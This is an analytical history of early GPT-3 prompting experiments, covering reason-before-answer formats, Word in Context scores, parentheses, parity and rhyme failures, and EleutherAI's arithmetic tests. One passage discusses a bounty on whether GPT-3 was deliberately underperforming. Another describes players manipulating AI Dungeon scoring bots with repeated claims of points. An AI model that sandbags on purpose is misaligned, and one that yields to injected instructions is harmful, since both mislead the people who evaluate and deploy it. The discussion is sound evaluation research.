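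Users can also help GPT-3 by selecting its good answers, and this help is harder to see in a transcript. Another commenter under Robertson's post recommended starting with about four examples, asking a new question, and re-rolling until GPT-3 gave a good answer, which "might take a lot of rolls". The commenter said that after about three rounds of this, the model would do much better than with the first examples alone. The good answers stay in the text as further examples, so the later improvement may be real, but the person selecting them has to know which answers are good.

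One way to find out how much the human contributes is to fix the prompts and copying rules in advance, run them on many new problems without intervening, and count the correct answers. Robertson wanted people to focus less on spectacle and more on reproducibility, but his post doesn't include such a count. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, later did one for a different task and found that GPT-3 was significantly more reliable when it solved the problem in parts.

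## Asking for a reason before the answer: Word in Context and Latitude's game bots

In the summer of 2020, Matt Brockman, a developer with access to OpenAI's own interface, made a count of this kind using Word in Context, a test on which GPT-3 had scored no better than chance in OpenAI's paper. Brockman had GPT-3 write down what the word meant in each sentence before comparing the two meanings, and it got 69% of the items right. In early 2021 Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, described a simpler version of the idea as a general way to write prompts.

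### The format

A few-shot prompt normally consists of inputs and outputs. In *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* (2021), Latitude recommended adding a line between each input and its output, giving a reason for the answer. The table applies both formats to two real Word in Context items, but the reason is invented.

| Part of the prompt | Plain format | Format with a reason |
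|---|---|---|
| Solved example, input | admit: "The French doors admit onto the yard." / "He admitted his errors." | the same |
| Solved example, reason | none | The doors give a way through, while the man confesses. |
| Solved example, output | different | different |
| New item, input | carry: "You must carry your camping gear." / "Sound carries well over water." | the same |
| Last line, left open | output: | reason: |

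GPT-3 has to answer immediately with the plain prompt, but with the other it first writes a reason, perhaps that a person transports gear while sound travels. It then follows the pattern of the examples by adding the output line and filling in its answer.

The thoughts in parentheses that blixt used in 2020 also come before the answer, though some added little to it. In the "carry" example, the reason contains nearly everything the answer depends on.

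Robertson had to talk GPT-3 through his problem. In this format, the user only has to write the examples and can then use the same prompt on hundreds of new items, which makes it possible to measure the results.

### Brockman's 69%

Brockman's own method in 2020 was more elaborate than Latitude's template. It was a form of decomposition, because he made three separate requests for each item.

In the first request, a character called Tom said the first sentence, the narrator asked him what the word meant there, and GPT-3 completed his reply with a synonym. For "break" in "My daughter's fancy wedding is going to break me!", it generated "to bankrupt" or "to ruin". The second request did the same for the other sentence, with the first reply still in the text so that GPT-3 could repeat its synonym if the sense was the same. In the third, Tom said the word meant one thing and Jerry said it meant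 another, and GPT-3 generated an answer to whether they were basically saying the same thing.

The third request included the synonyms but not the original sentences, so the sentences could affect GPT-3's answer only through the synonyms it had already written.

GPT-3 also wrote much of its own prompt. Brockman took ten nouns and ten verbs from the end of the dataset's training portion and had GPT-3 supply synonyms without giving it any examples. Some were poor. For "to classify" it gave "to classify", and for "to play", as in playing the casinos, it gave "to cheat". Brockman's notes marked a few as bad, but he kept them all in this run. For the third request, he used eight solved comparisons for nouns and eight for verbs, with the dataset's own answers. He set the temperature to zero, so GPT-3 always took the likeliest token, and he did not retry for better outputs.

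He ran this on the whole development set, the part of a dataset that researchers use while adjusting a method. It has 638 items, half with the same sense and half with different senses. GPT-3 got 442 right, or 69.3%. It did better on nouns (71.6%) than on verbs (65.4%), and about equally well on same-sense and different-sense items.

With 638 items, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so luck cannot explain a score 19 points above chance. Selection is a more serious worry, because Brockman had been adjusting his prompts against the same items he used to measure them. His code still contains remarks from what seems to be an earlier version, which scored 67.24% on those items. This probably inflated the score a little, but it could not have produced the whole effect. The best of a thousand prompts that produced random answers would be expected to score only about 56%.

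The comparison with OpenAI's 49.4% is also imperfect, because that score came from the separate test set and Brockman did not run a plain prompt of his own on the development set. Still, OpenAI's researchers had tried several phrasings without success, and a difference between two sets of similar items is unlikely to account for 20 points.

The errors give some idea of how the method worked. In a short trial on training items, GPT-3 glossed "end" as "conclusion" both for the inglorious end of an experiment and for an end that was exciting, then answered that the senses were the same, which the dataset counts as wrong. The answer was reasonable given the synonyms, but they were too coarse to separate the two senses. In another item, GPT-3 glossed the "life" that actors try to give a play as "success" and the life of a milk carton as "existence". Its answer was correct, although the first gloss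 is doubtful.

### One prompt instead of three

Brockman later tested a version much closer to Latitude's template while working for OthersideAI, the company behind the writing tool HyperWrite. Brockman (2023) reports in *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do Word in Context* that he used a single prompt with ten solved examples, each with a line explaining the word's meaning in both sentences. With this prompt, the original GPT-3, which OpenAI sold under the name Davinci, scored 60% on the development set.

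That is clearly above chance, but the gain is only about half as large as in 2020. The three-request method may have worked better because each request was simpler or because its examples suited GPT-3 better, but the two runs differ in too many ways to tell. It would be misleading to quote the 69% as the result of adding one line to a prompt.

The original model's score also depended on layout, falling to 57% when Brockman put the same material into JSON, a format for structured data, and to 55% when he made it look like program code. A newer model, text-davinci-002, scored 39% with the plain-text layout and 63% with JSON. A model that could not tell the senses apart should score about 50%, so 39% suggests a problem with the layout. OthersideAI's *Re-Running Word in Context* (2023) calls the result "a bit weird" and does not explain it.

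The original GPT-3 also seems to have needed the examples. It scored 47% when the prompt asked for both meanings but included no solved examples. GPT-4 needed neither the examples nor the written-out meanings. OthersideAI tested it without examples and measured 73% when it wrote out the meanings and 72% when it did not. Brockman warned that the later models might have seen the development set in training, so their scores are a less reliable guide to ability than the original's.

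Researchers could easily have missed the 2020 result, because Brockman had posted it on what OthersideAI later called "an obscure wiki", without a readable write-up. Nearly two years later, Tabasi, Rezaee and Pilehvar (2022) still reported that no existing few-shot approach, including GPT-3's, did meaningfully better than chance on Word in Context, a dataset Pilehvar had helped to create.

### Latitude's explanation

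Latitude's post credits the discovery to one of the company's researchers, presumably Brockman, who had worked on the problem "last summer". It suggests that GPT-3 stores a great deal of information in its network, but that a single pass often fails to use the relevant part when predicting the next token. If the model first writes that information out, it becomes part of the text and is more likely to affect the answer.

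In the "carry" example, GPT-3 could describe either sense of the word if asked. A plain prompt requires it to recall both senses and compare them before it writes anything. Once it has written both descriptions, it only has to compare them. This is close to the idea that written steps give the model more working space, except that here it uses the extra space mostly for recall.

A simpler possibility is that the reasons in the solved examples just make the task clearer, and so would help even if GPT-3 never wrote its own. One of blixt's readers had suggested putting the answer before the reason, which would test this. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) later ran this test on school mathematics problems in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. When the reasoning came after the answer, their models did about as well as with no reasoning.

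That result counts against the simpler possibility, at least for mathematics. It fits Latitude's view that the reason has to be in the text before the answer. Wei and colleagues also concluded that working through steps does more than activate stored knowledge. This is plausible for sums, which require calculation. But Word in Context depends much more on recall, and Latitude's account may well explain most of the effect there.

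Latitude is less careful about how far the finding extends. Its post describes GPT-3 as no better than chance on both Word in Context and a second test, Adversarial Natural Language Inference, which involves judging whether one statement follows from or contradicts another, but OpenAI had found GPT-3 well above chance in one of the second test's three rounds. Latitude gives no new score for that test, and in 2023 Brockman still listed it as something to try.

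Latitude also wrote that users could chain several reasons together, and that larger models such as Davinci could manage more steps than smaller ones such as Curie. Latitude did not know how many steps each size could handle. Wei and colleagues later supported the general pattern when they found that written reasoning helped only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more.

### The scoring bots

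Latitude used the format in AI Dungeon. Over a weekend in early December 2020, its staff built bots that read each event in a story and returned a score. Each solved example contained an event, a line headed "Analysis" and a number. The game showed the analysis to the player as a comment and added the number to the player's total.

The bots showed different personalities in their comments. When the staff told several of them that they were writing a blog post about the bots, SuccessBot awarded five points. SantaBot complained that they should have written a book and took away two points.

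SantaBot was meant to reward Christmas spirit, but its first examples all deducted points. In one, a player lifts a car and saves everyone, but the analysis is that the player should have trained more. SantaBot was harsh as a result, and Latitude made it milder by adding examples of good deeds, such as feeding orphans, which earned two points. The analysis line therefore showed the model what standard to apply as well as prompting it to describe the event.

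Players soon worked out how to manipulate the bots' scoring. If they kept typing that they got 100,000 points, their moves acted as further examples, and eventually the bot awarded 100,000 points every time. Latitude then capped gains at 20 points per move but left losses uncapped.

After Christmas the company built a survival game in which a single request produced the analysis, the number of kills, the change in health and any loot. One request was cheaper and faster than several, and a model about the size of Curie could handle it. Players talked this bot into giving them modern tanks and houses.

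The bots show that the format was practical enough for a commercial game. They add little to the evidence that the format improves accuracy, because Latitude did not report how often the scores were right or compare them with scores from a prompt without the analysis line.

### Cantino's "show its work"

The software developer Andrew Cantino recommended the same format in 2021, in a blog post titled *How to dramatically improve the reasoning ability of GPT-3*. He compared it to asking a student to show their work. His main example asks whether a product would be good to sell to a start-up. The prompt contains four solved cases, here with the reasons in shortened form:

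| Product | Reason | Good for start-ups? |
|---|---|---|
| Global office space management | Start-ups are small and have no global offices | No |
| Ticket system for in-house legal teams | Start-ups are usually too small to have such a team | No |
| Recruiting and interviewing software | Start-ups do a lot of recruiting | Yes |
| Website copy optimization | Start-ups focus on growth and need better websites | Yes |

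The new product was a suite of legal compliance tools. Without the reasons, GPT-3 gave "Yes" a probability of 53.25% and "No" 42.20%. With them, it wrote that start-ups are small and don't have a legal department, and then gave "Yes" 9.68% and "No" 88.19%.

Cantino counted this as an improvement because he thought "Yes" was wrong, but that is debatable. A start-up that handles payments or medical records has to comply with the law from its first day, and having no lawyers might be a good reason to buy software. GPT-3's almost even split was arguably a sensible response to an ambiguous question.

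The reasons also showed GPT-3 how Cantino judged products. Two of the four depend on start-ups being small, and one is that start-ups seldom have legal teams. GPT-3's reason for rejecting the compliance tools is close to a copy of that one. The change could therefore have come from GPT-3 learning his criteria, with very little reasoning about the new product. He could have checked by stating the criteria at the top of the prompt and still asking for an immediate answer. If "No" had then reached a similar probability, writing the reason first would have accounted for little of the change.

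The 88.19% is easy to misread too. It is the probability of "No" after GPT-3 had written one particular reason. The overall probability is an average over all the reasons r that it might have written:

P(No) = Σ P(r) × P(No | r)

Suppose GPT-3 would write an unfavourable reason 60% of the time and then answer "No" with 88% probability. The other 40% of the time, it would write a favourable reason and answer "No" with only 10% probability. The overall probability of "No" would be about 57% (0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.10). These figures are invented, but they show how an answer can look confident when the choice of reason was close to even. Cantino used a low temperature, which makes the most likely reason appear more often and the alternatives less often.

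To check whether the result was a fluke, he tried one more case, asking GPT-3 to classify the sentence "Some dogs are smaller than cats" as logically correct or incorrect. It first answered "Incorrect". When the examples included a line of analysis, it wrote that some dogs are smaller than some cats and answered "Correct".

This example is better, because most people would agree on the answer and none of the sample analyses mentions the size of animals. The analysis helped by settling an ambiguity. "Smaller than cats" could mean smaller than cats in general, and GPT-3 restated it as a claim about some cats. Brockman's synonyms helped in a similar way. But Cantino gave no probabilities here, so the first answer may have been only slightly more likely than the alternative, and two examples he chose himself can't support the "dramatically" in his title. He refers readers to Brockman's work on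 Word in Context, which is much stronger evidence for the same technique.

### The same structure in 2022

Wei and colleagues built their prompts from what they called triples, each made up of an input, a chain of thought and an output. This is the same structure as Latitude's input, reason and output. In one of their examples, which would fit in Cantino's post, the question is whether a pear would sink in water. The chain of thought is that a pear is less dense than water and would float, so the answer is no.

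The mathematics examples in "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" usually had longer reasons than Brockman's and Cantino's, with several calculations in a row instead of a sentence or two. The testing differed more. The paper compared the same examples with and without the reasons on whole sets of problems whose answers did not depend on the prompt writer's opinion. Most of its mathematics tests used the same eight examples, so the reasons could not give away the criteria for a particular question as Cantino's had. Three people also wrote the reasons independently, and all three versions beat the plain prompt by a wide margin.

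## Where it failed, and the claim that failure proves little

Hobbyists in 2020 also spent many hours on tasks that GPT-3 kept getting wrong however they prompted it, especially balancing parentheses, telling odd numbers from even, and rhyming. People disagreed about what these failures meant, and Gwern argued that most of them meant very little.

### The parentheses bounty

Arthur Breitman, an AI Dungeon user, posted a transcript in which a teacher tries to teach a pupil called John about balanced parentheses. The string "( )" is balanced, for example, and "(" is not. John kept getting the answers wrong.

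Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who founded LessWrong, thought that either GPT-3 could not recognise balanced parentheses, or it could but wrote wrong answers because a pupil who talks like John would probably get them wrong. He offered OpenAI $1,000 if it could say definitively whether GPT-3 had been "deliberately" holding back in that run, and he expected nobody to collect. He would not pay for a demonstration that GPT-3 also failed under many other prompts, although he accepted that this would answer the question in a less interesting way.

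A LessWrong user copied the bounty offer into a thread, *$1000 bounty for OpenAI to show whether GPT3 was…*, and others there started testing. Breitman thought that GPT-3 had not been pretending and that the game explained a lot of the behaviour. If a player asks a young nephew in a story to define a monotreme, the model will predict that he doesn't know, but it will probably supply a definition if it is given plain text that announces one.

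The transcript gave some evidence against the idea that GPT-3 could have answered correctly. One commenter counted 18 correct answers from John out of 32. Guessing would give 16 on average, and 18 or more about 30% of the time. Breitman had also cut some incorrect feedback from the teacher, and a story about a struggling pupil would not explain the teacher's mistakes.

The player who offered AI Dungeon characters $1,000 for learning to balance parentheses was trying to settle this question. If GPT-3 was acting out a slow pupil, a machine in the story should do better, because nobody expects a machine to pretend it can't do the task. The player invented a calculator that printed "BALANCED" or "UNBALANCED", and thought its answers were much more reliable. But the calculator rejected the second of the first three expressions it checked, (A+B)^2, (A-B)^2 and (C+D)^2, although all three are balanced.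 A simulated Python session could not tell whether code with unbalanced parentheses should run.

In another attempt, a mathematician in the story wrote out examples of strings of balanced parentheses. Eventually GPT-3 produced nothing but opening parentheses, since each one made another more likely. The player had the mathematician break off and call this ridiculous. GPT-3 copied the interruptions for a while, then went back to the parentheses. The player concluded that the model was doing something close to autocomplete, and that Yudkowsky was demanding far too much rigour from anyone who doubted his suspicion.

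That is a sensible conclusion about pretending, but it leaves open whether GPT-3 could do the task. Another commenter found a prompt that got four strings out of four right, on first attempts and without selection:

| String | GPT-3's answer |
|---|---|
| ( ) | Balanced |
| ( | Unbalanced |
| ) ( | Unbalanced |
| | Balanced |

The commenter took this as proof that GPT-3 could handle a small number of parentheses, but random guessing would get all four answers right one time in 16. A crude rule that calls a string balanced if it starts with an opening parenthesis and has an even number of symbols would also get all four right. That rule would fail on "( (", which was not among the four. Matt Brockman, testing through OpenAI's interface, found that GPT-3 could fix the parentheses in code such as f(f(f(x))) but did badly with parentheses on their own. He suspected that GPT-3 had a general difficulty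 with counting.

A shorter exchange in the thread shows why transcripts could not settle the matter. A player asks Holo for 8 + 2 + 8 + 1 + 1. She guesses 19, looks at a screen, and is disappointed to read the correct answer, 20. The transcript would be the same whether GPT-3 could have given 20 from the start and wrote 19 because Holo was losing a game, or got the sum wrong the first time and right the second.

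One commenter instead proposed giving the same problem to a clever character and a stupid one, comparing the probability GPT-3 assigned to the correct answer in each case, and repeating this with harder problems. A large gap would show that the choice of character was suppressing correct answers. Yudkowsky still would not know whether the model had worked out the right answer during Breitman's run, because finding out would require looking at the computation inside the network.

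### Parity

The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is whether it contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Finding it is awkward for a model that works by resemblance, because two long strings that differ in only one digit have opposite parities.

The LessWrong question *How well can the GPT architecture solve the parity task* contradicts itself. Its instructions call for a 1 when the number of 1s is even, but its examples give a 1 when the number is odd. A person given both would not know which to follow, so a failure on that exact prompt would be little evidence about whether a model can compute parity.

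Gwern tried the task and reported that GPT-3 could not do it. He put spaces between the digits so that each would be its own token, but GPT-3 generally copied the previous line. It gave 0 and 1 roughly equal probabilities, and adding more examples did not change this. These probabilities are more informative than a run of wrong answers because they show that the model was not giving the right answer a higher probability and missing it only through random sampling.

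He later added that users had been solving more and more problems with GPT-3 by rewriting them as procedures, and that this might work for parity too, though he called it "somewhat cheating". The procedure only has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, switching at each 1. For 1101, it gives odd, even, even, odd.

Two Twitter users tried giving GPT-3 written procedures for parity. One invented a notation for working out the parity of each pair of digits and found that GPT-3 followed the algorithm almost perfectly but was a little prone to mistakes. The other, who took the idea from an AI Dungeon example, found that GPT-3 needed to be told both what parity was and how to calculate it. When told to count the 1s, it got through the steps decently, but with some confusion.

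Almost following the procedure is not worth much here. Suppose each digit carries a chance e of a slip that turns odd into even or the reverse, independently of the others. Two slips cancel out, so the final answer is right whenever the number of slips is even. For n digits the probability of that is:

P(correct) = ½ × (1 + (1 − 2e)^n)

If GPT-3 has a 5% chance of a slip at each of 12 digits, its answer is right about 64% of the time, not far above guessing. With a 1% chance, it is right about 89% of the time. Both users had good reason to object to the flat claim that GPT-3 couldn't do parity, since it had learned something very like the method. But neither had shown that it could reliably give the parity of a long string.

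### Rhyming

oceaninthemiddleofanisland, whose comment recommended drafts, plans and critics for hard problems, expected the same strategies to help with rhyme. An edit to the comment reports that the attempts failed.

GPT-3 could rhyme to some extent. When the user filled its input with groups of rhyming words, about 40–60% of the words it wrote next rhymed. The rest were spelled as if they should rhyme, like "dough", "cough" and "rough". Giving it several attempts at a poem did not help, nor did reminding it of the word to rhyme with between lines or having it write in a phonetic alphabet first. When the user supplied the rhyming words, GPT-3 used them properly for only a few lines. Generating several versions of each line and keeping the ones that rhymed did work, but it relied on the user to pick out the rhymes.

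Gwern attributed GPT-3's trouble with rhyme to the way its text is split into tokens. Two words that sound alike may have no token in common, so GPT-3 has to learn which words rhyme almost pair by pair. This explanation also fits several other failures that users repaired. GPT-3 got better at anagrams when users put spaces between the letters, and at arithmetic when they put commas in large numbers, because both changes gave it more consistent tokens. No such formatting change made it rhyme fluently.

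oceaninthemiddleofanisland suspected a different cause, that GPT-3 could not look ahead to the end of a line. The user tried Russian, whose spelling is mostly phonetic and which GPT-3 seemed to receive letter by letter. If tokens were the whole problem, Russian rhymes should have been much better, but they were still poor. The test is not decisive, because Russian made up only about 0.2% of GPT-3's training data.

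Written steps could not help very directly with either problem. A multiplication can be broken into smaller ones that GPT-3 can do, but judging whether two words sound alike can't be broken into easier steps if the model lacks information about how words sound.

### Presence but not absence

Gwern made the general argument in his 2020 essay on GPT-3, under the heading "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". GPT-3 may fail because the prompt is badly written or has too few examples, or because the sampling settings are wrong. He wrote that what matters is "not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works".

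In this argument, "the model can do X" means that some prompt gets the model to do X reliably. One such prompt is enough to prove the claim, but failures can't refute it while other prompts remain untried, because each failure rules out only the prompt that was used. The number of prompts that fit into GPT-3's input is finite, but with about 50,000 possible tokens and room for 2,048 of them, that number has more than 9,600 digits, which is too many prompts to test.

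He compared testing GPT-3 to testing a child. A psychologist giving an IQ test first has to win the child's cooperation, because a child who dislikes the psychologist can easily fail on purpose. A low score would then not measure the child's intelligence. A high score is better evidence, because it is "hard to ace an IQ test by accident". GPT-3 did not need to dislike anyone to underperform. A base model writes a wrong answer whenever that is the likely continuation, even if it could have answered correctly with another prompt.

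The best example of the argument is a blog post from that July, Kevin Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020). Lacker asked GPT-3 ordinary questions and then absurd ones, such as how many eyes the sun has. It answered that the sun has one eye. Lacker wrote that GPT-3 did not quite know how to say that a question was nonsense. But every example question in his prompt had a proper answer, and GPT-3 had continued that pattern. When Nick Cammarata wrote a prompt whose examples pointed out nonsense questions, GPT-3 pointed out new ones too.

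Word in Context fits the argument too, since Brockman found a procedure that worked where OpenAI's phrasings had failed.

The argument's heading, though, is looser than its careful version. Sampling means generating an answer, and one right answer doesn't show that a prompt works reliably, since a random guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. "Some prompt" also needs a restriction, because a prompt that contains the answer will produce it without showing that the model could solve the problem.

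In *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021), the blogger nostalgebraist questioned what it means to say that GPT-3 "can" do something. The blogger saw no stable set of skills that GPT-3 drew on as needed, only stretches of success and failure at imitating very many kinds of people. A commenter on the essay had measured something similar. GPT-3 sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time from a plain description of the task, 50% of the time with ten solved examples, and 76% of the time when the request looked like documentation for Python code.

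By Gwern's reasoning, the 76% is the figure that matters, and the other two show only what happens with worse prompts. nostalgebraist doubted that GPT-3 had anything like a sorting algorithm that the first two prompts had failed to reach, because a real algorithm should work for lists of any length and in most settings. The blogger thought GPT-3 was more likely averaging over compressed memories of programming tutorials, which was good enough for short lists of small numbers. The two views predict different results for long lists of unusual numbers. On either view, GPT-3 can sort five small numbers fairly often, and the disagreement is over whether to call this an ability to sort.

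### Picking from many tries

Critics of GPT-3 enthusiasts had a simpler complaint, which was that anyone can find a success by trying often enough. If a prompt works with probability p and a user tries it k times, the probability of at least one success is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a prompt works 20% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 67% in five tries (1 − 0.8^5) and 89% in ten. A user who posts only the best result can therefore usually show a success from a prompt that fails four times out of five.

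One user in the bounty thread asked a fictional Stephen Hawking how Bob, who knows no French, would respond if asked to summarise a French book he was pretending to read. One of GPT-3's better replies was that Bob "wouldn't say anything", since he had no idea what the book said. The user reported that only 20–30% of the completions showed this kind of understanding, and posted bad ones along with the good ones. At a 30% success rate, five tries would produce at least one decent answer 83% of the time. A reader who saw only the best reply, without the user's note, would have had a very different impression of how reliably GPT-3 answered the question.

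Not everyone needed many tries. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, had published common-sense questions that GPT-2 got wrong. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* put them to GPT-3, which answered them all well. The commenter remembered re-rolling only once, because the game had frozen. This is decent evidence that GPT-3 could answer that kind of question, but the commenter went rather far in concluding that Marcus was wrong about understanding in general.

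Editing is another form of selection, and readers can't easily detect it. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, raises this problem about published conversations between a Google researcher and Google's model LaMDA. The blogger suspected special training and heavy editing, asked Google twice for unedited output and got no reply. The blogger saw no way to assess the claims without a demonstration that others could reproduce.

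An ability with a low success rate can still be useful. If a program can check the answers, it can run the prompt ten times and keep a correct one without a person choosing. Such a program is easy to write for balanced parentheses. In the example of Bob and his French book, somebody has to read the answers, so the result depends partly on that person's understanding.

### Marcus and Davis

Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued the sceptical case in an August 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, *GPT-3, Bloviator*. They found that GPT-3 had serious problems in every area of reasoning they tested. OpenAI had put off their requests for access indefinitely, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts.

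Unlike most of the enthusiasts, Marcus and Davis published their full set of results, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests, but called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult, tried them on AI Dungeon first, and dropped those that the game answered reasonably, without keeping a record. They were open about this selection, which ran in the opposite direction from the hobbyists'.

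Their figures nevertheless support part of Gwern's case. Every prompt on the list was there because AI Dungeon had handled it badly, yet plain GPT-3 gave a good answer in 45% of the tests. Failure in the game was therefore poor evidence about the model behind it. The sampling settings also mattered. In one prompt, your mother was in Barcelona and your father was in Tokyo when you were born. GPT-3 continued that you were born in Barcelona at temperature zero, but in Tokyo with more randomness.

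Other failures persisted under different settings. In the best-known example, you pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, try to smell it but cannot because of a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." With more randomness, it wrote that you were very sick instead. Grape juice is harmless, but a writer would normally mention the sniffing and the cold only if something was wrong with the drink, so the prompt may have tested GPT-3's grasp of story conventions more than its knowledge of juice.

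Two years later, the blogger Scott Alexander reran six of the failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 in *My Bet*. Four answers were right, one was questionable and one was wrong. Davis and Marcus (2022) replied in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that retesting only past failures can detect improvement but never deterioration. They were right, and random sampling makes the problem worse. If each prompt had an even chance of success every time, an unimproved model would still get four or more of six earlier failures right 34% of the time.

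Davis and Marcus then ran 80 of their examples on the newer version and counted 50% as successes, compared with 45% in 2020. With so few examples, a five-point difference could easily be chance. GPT-3 did worse on one prompt, in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. It had correctly answered seven in 2020 but said five in 2022. They did see real progress in style, with fewer bizarre answers and digressions.

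These reruns were fair comparisons between versions because the prompts stayed almost the same. For the same reason, they are weak evidence of what GPT-3 could have done with other prompts. Marcus and Davis asked it to continue a story without asking it to work anything out first. Gwern wanted critics to try a variety of prompts and settings before announcing that a model could not do something. That was good advice for people with accounts, but it was harder for Marcus and Davis to follow because OpenAI had refused them access and they had to send every prompt through a friend.

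### How much a failed search is worth

Sceptics can fairly object that if every failure is the fault of the prompt, as Gwern's argument implies, no test could show that GPT-3 cannot do a task. The same reasoning could equally defend a claim that GPT-3 can predict lottery numbers and a claim that it can add.

Gwern himself accepted that failures could sometimes show a real limit. He listed four usual causes of failure: short memory, bad prompts, tokens and random sampling. Once he had ruled those out, he would consider whether language models can't do the task. He went further on rhyming, predicting that no clever prompt would suddenly make GPT-3 fluent. Many users tried to prove him wrong and failed. The long list of failed attempts, together with his explanation of why the ability should be missing, made a good case that GPT-3 could not rhyme fluently.

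Failure can count as evidence without being proof, and how much it counts depends on the search. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that a working prompt exists, and d the probability that the search would find one if it did. After the search fails, the probability that a working prompt exists is:

P(exists | not found) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that GPT-3 has some ability. If it does, one hasty prompt might have a 10% chance of finding it, so a failure lowers the probability only to about 47%. If a more thorough search has a 90% chance of finding it, a failure lowers the probability to about 9%. Gwern was right that one failed prompt proves little, but his critics are right that the failure of a thorough search should change people's minds.

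Successes need the same discipline. Fixing the prompt in advance and reporting every run on new problems, as Brockman largely did for Word in Context, addresses the complaint that successes were picked from many tries. The commenter with the parentheses prompt could have done the same in an afternoon. Guessing would get all 20 strings right less than once in a million attempts, and longer strings would have exposed the crude rule. Such a test also makes the claim refutable, because it replaces "GPT-3 can balance parentheses" with something a sceptic can check, such as "This prompt balances strings of up to ten parentheses at least 95% of the time."

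Researchers still conclude from a model's failure at a task that it lacks the ability to do it. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) notes that language models fail on tasks people find trivial, and takes this to indicate that the models are "not capable of certain types of human-like reasoning". Whether this follows depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched for a better prompt, and the same is true when someone tests a model before release.

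Nobody knows how likely a prompter is to find an ability that a model has. OpenAI's researchers knew GPT-3 better than anyone in the spring of 2020, and after trying several phrasings on Word in Context, they had some reason to think they would have found the ability if it was there. But they had not tried letting the model describe what the word meant in each sentence before answering.

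## A measured test in arithmetic, and why written steps help

In *A Preliminary Exploration into Factored Cognition with Language Models*, the volunteer research group EleutherAI reported how often GPT-3 evaluated arithmetic expressions correctly with and without written steps. Robertson's post had no such count. Factored cognition means solving hard problems by breaking them into smaller ones. The group chose arithmetic because a program could generate the problems and check the answers, and because GPT-3 was bad at it.

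The post probably dates from the autumn of 2021. One of the experimenters linked to it in a comment under nost's essay of 26 November and wrote that a few of the results had "eventually" gone up there, so the group probably ran the experiment some time before posting. In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern also places EleutherAI ahead of the academic groups that rediscovered the effect.

### Nested expressions

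EleutherAI's program put operations inside one another, alternating multiplication with addition or subtraction. The depth of an expression set how many operations GPT-3 had to do in sequence. At depth 1 the problems were slightly harder versions of the one-digit composites in OpenAI's paper, such as 9*(7+5). An invented example shows how a deeper one looks when solved in steps:

> (7 + (5 − 2) × 4) × 3 = (7 + 3 × 4) × 3 = (7 + 12) × 3 = 19 × 3 = 57

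After each equals sign, the expression appears again with one operation replaced by its result. At each step, GPT-3 had to find an operation it could do, do it, and copy the rest correctly.

EleutherAI tested three kinds of prompt, each with ten solved examples. In the first, the examples showed every step, and GPT-3 could write up to 256 tokens. The group took the number after the last equals sign as GPT-3's answer. In the direct prompt, the examples showed only the expression and the result. The padded prompt was the direct prompt with a row of spaces added before the equals sign to make it as long as a worked solution.

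| Depth | With steps (% correct) | Direct (% correct) | Direct, padded (% correct) | Malformed responses, with steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35 | 15.40 | 13.90 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 39.45 | 4.40 | 2.75 | 25.75 |
| 3 | 17.20 | 1.60 | 1.45 | 46.25 |

With steps, GPT-3 got about four times as many answers right at depth 1, nine times as many at depth 2 and almost eleven times as many at depth 3. EleutherAI does not give the number of problems, but every score is a multiple of 0.05%, which would fit 2,000 problems per score, the number OpenAI used. If so, chance could move a score by only a percentage point or two.

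The direct score at depth 1 is also close to the 21.3% in OpenAI's paper. EleutherAI attributed the difference to its slightly harder problems and to its use of 10 examples rather than the 100 it believed OpenAI had used. OpenAI had used 50, but this doesn't change the argument. EleutherAI's scores with steps strongly suggest that GPT-3 could do the operations in most of these problems but had lacked the space to work through the steps.

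A response counted as malformed if it had the wrong number of steps or if a step was not a valid expression, most often because its brackets did not match. AI Dungeon players had struggled to get GPT-3 to balance parentheses as a separate task, and the same weakness spoiled many of its calculations in this test.

### Branched functions and word problems

EleutherAI also tried problems that branch. If g(x) = 2 × f(x + 1) + 5 × f(x − 3), then working out g(5) requires f(6) and f(2). If another function h depends on two values of g, it requires four values of f, and each new level doubles that number. GPT-3 handled these problems in separate requests, some listing the values needed and others combining them. This resembles Robertson's two instances, except that GPT-3 also worked out how to split each problem.

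It got 22.0% right at depth 1, 5.7% at depth 2 and 0.9% at depth 3, compared with 2.8%, 0.6% and 0.0% when it answered directly. Splitting helped, but accuracy fell much faster than with the nested expressions.

Part of the fall may come from mistakes in the prompts. In the published prompt for splitting problems, g is defined as above, but the solved example for g(5) has the wrong values to request, f(3) and f(7). In the prompt for combining results, one example turns 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 into 35 + 38 instead of 32 + 44, then gives the correct total, 76. This looks like a bug rather than a typing error, because a program that dropped the brackets from 4 × (9 − 1) and 4 × (9 + 2) would produce exactly 35 and 38. If GPT-3 received the prompts as published, it was working from examples with wrong requests and wrong steps, and the branched scores probably understate what splitting could do.

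Written steps made no clear difference on MathQA, a set of math word problems with five possible answers each. GPT-3 scored 21.81% with no examples, 20.77% with five examples that gave only answers, and 22.48% with five worked examples. Guessing would score 20%. EleutherAI suspected that the data were too messy and that the written solutions skipped too much. For example, a solution might use the fact that distance is speed times time without mentioning it, which leaves the hardest part of the problem inside a single step. Other researchers found that written steps lowered scores on MATH, a set of competition problems.

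### The output as working memory

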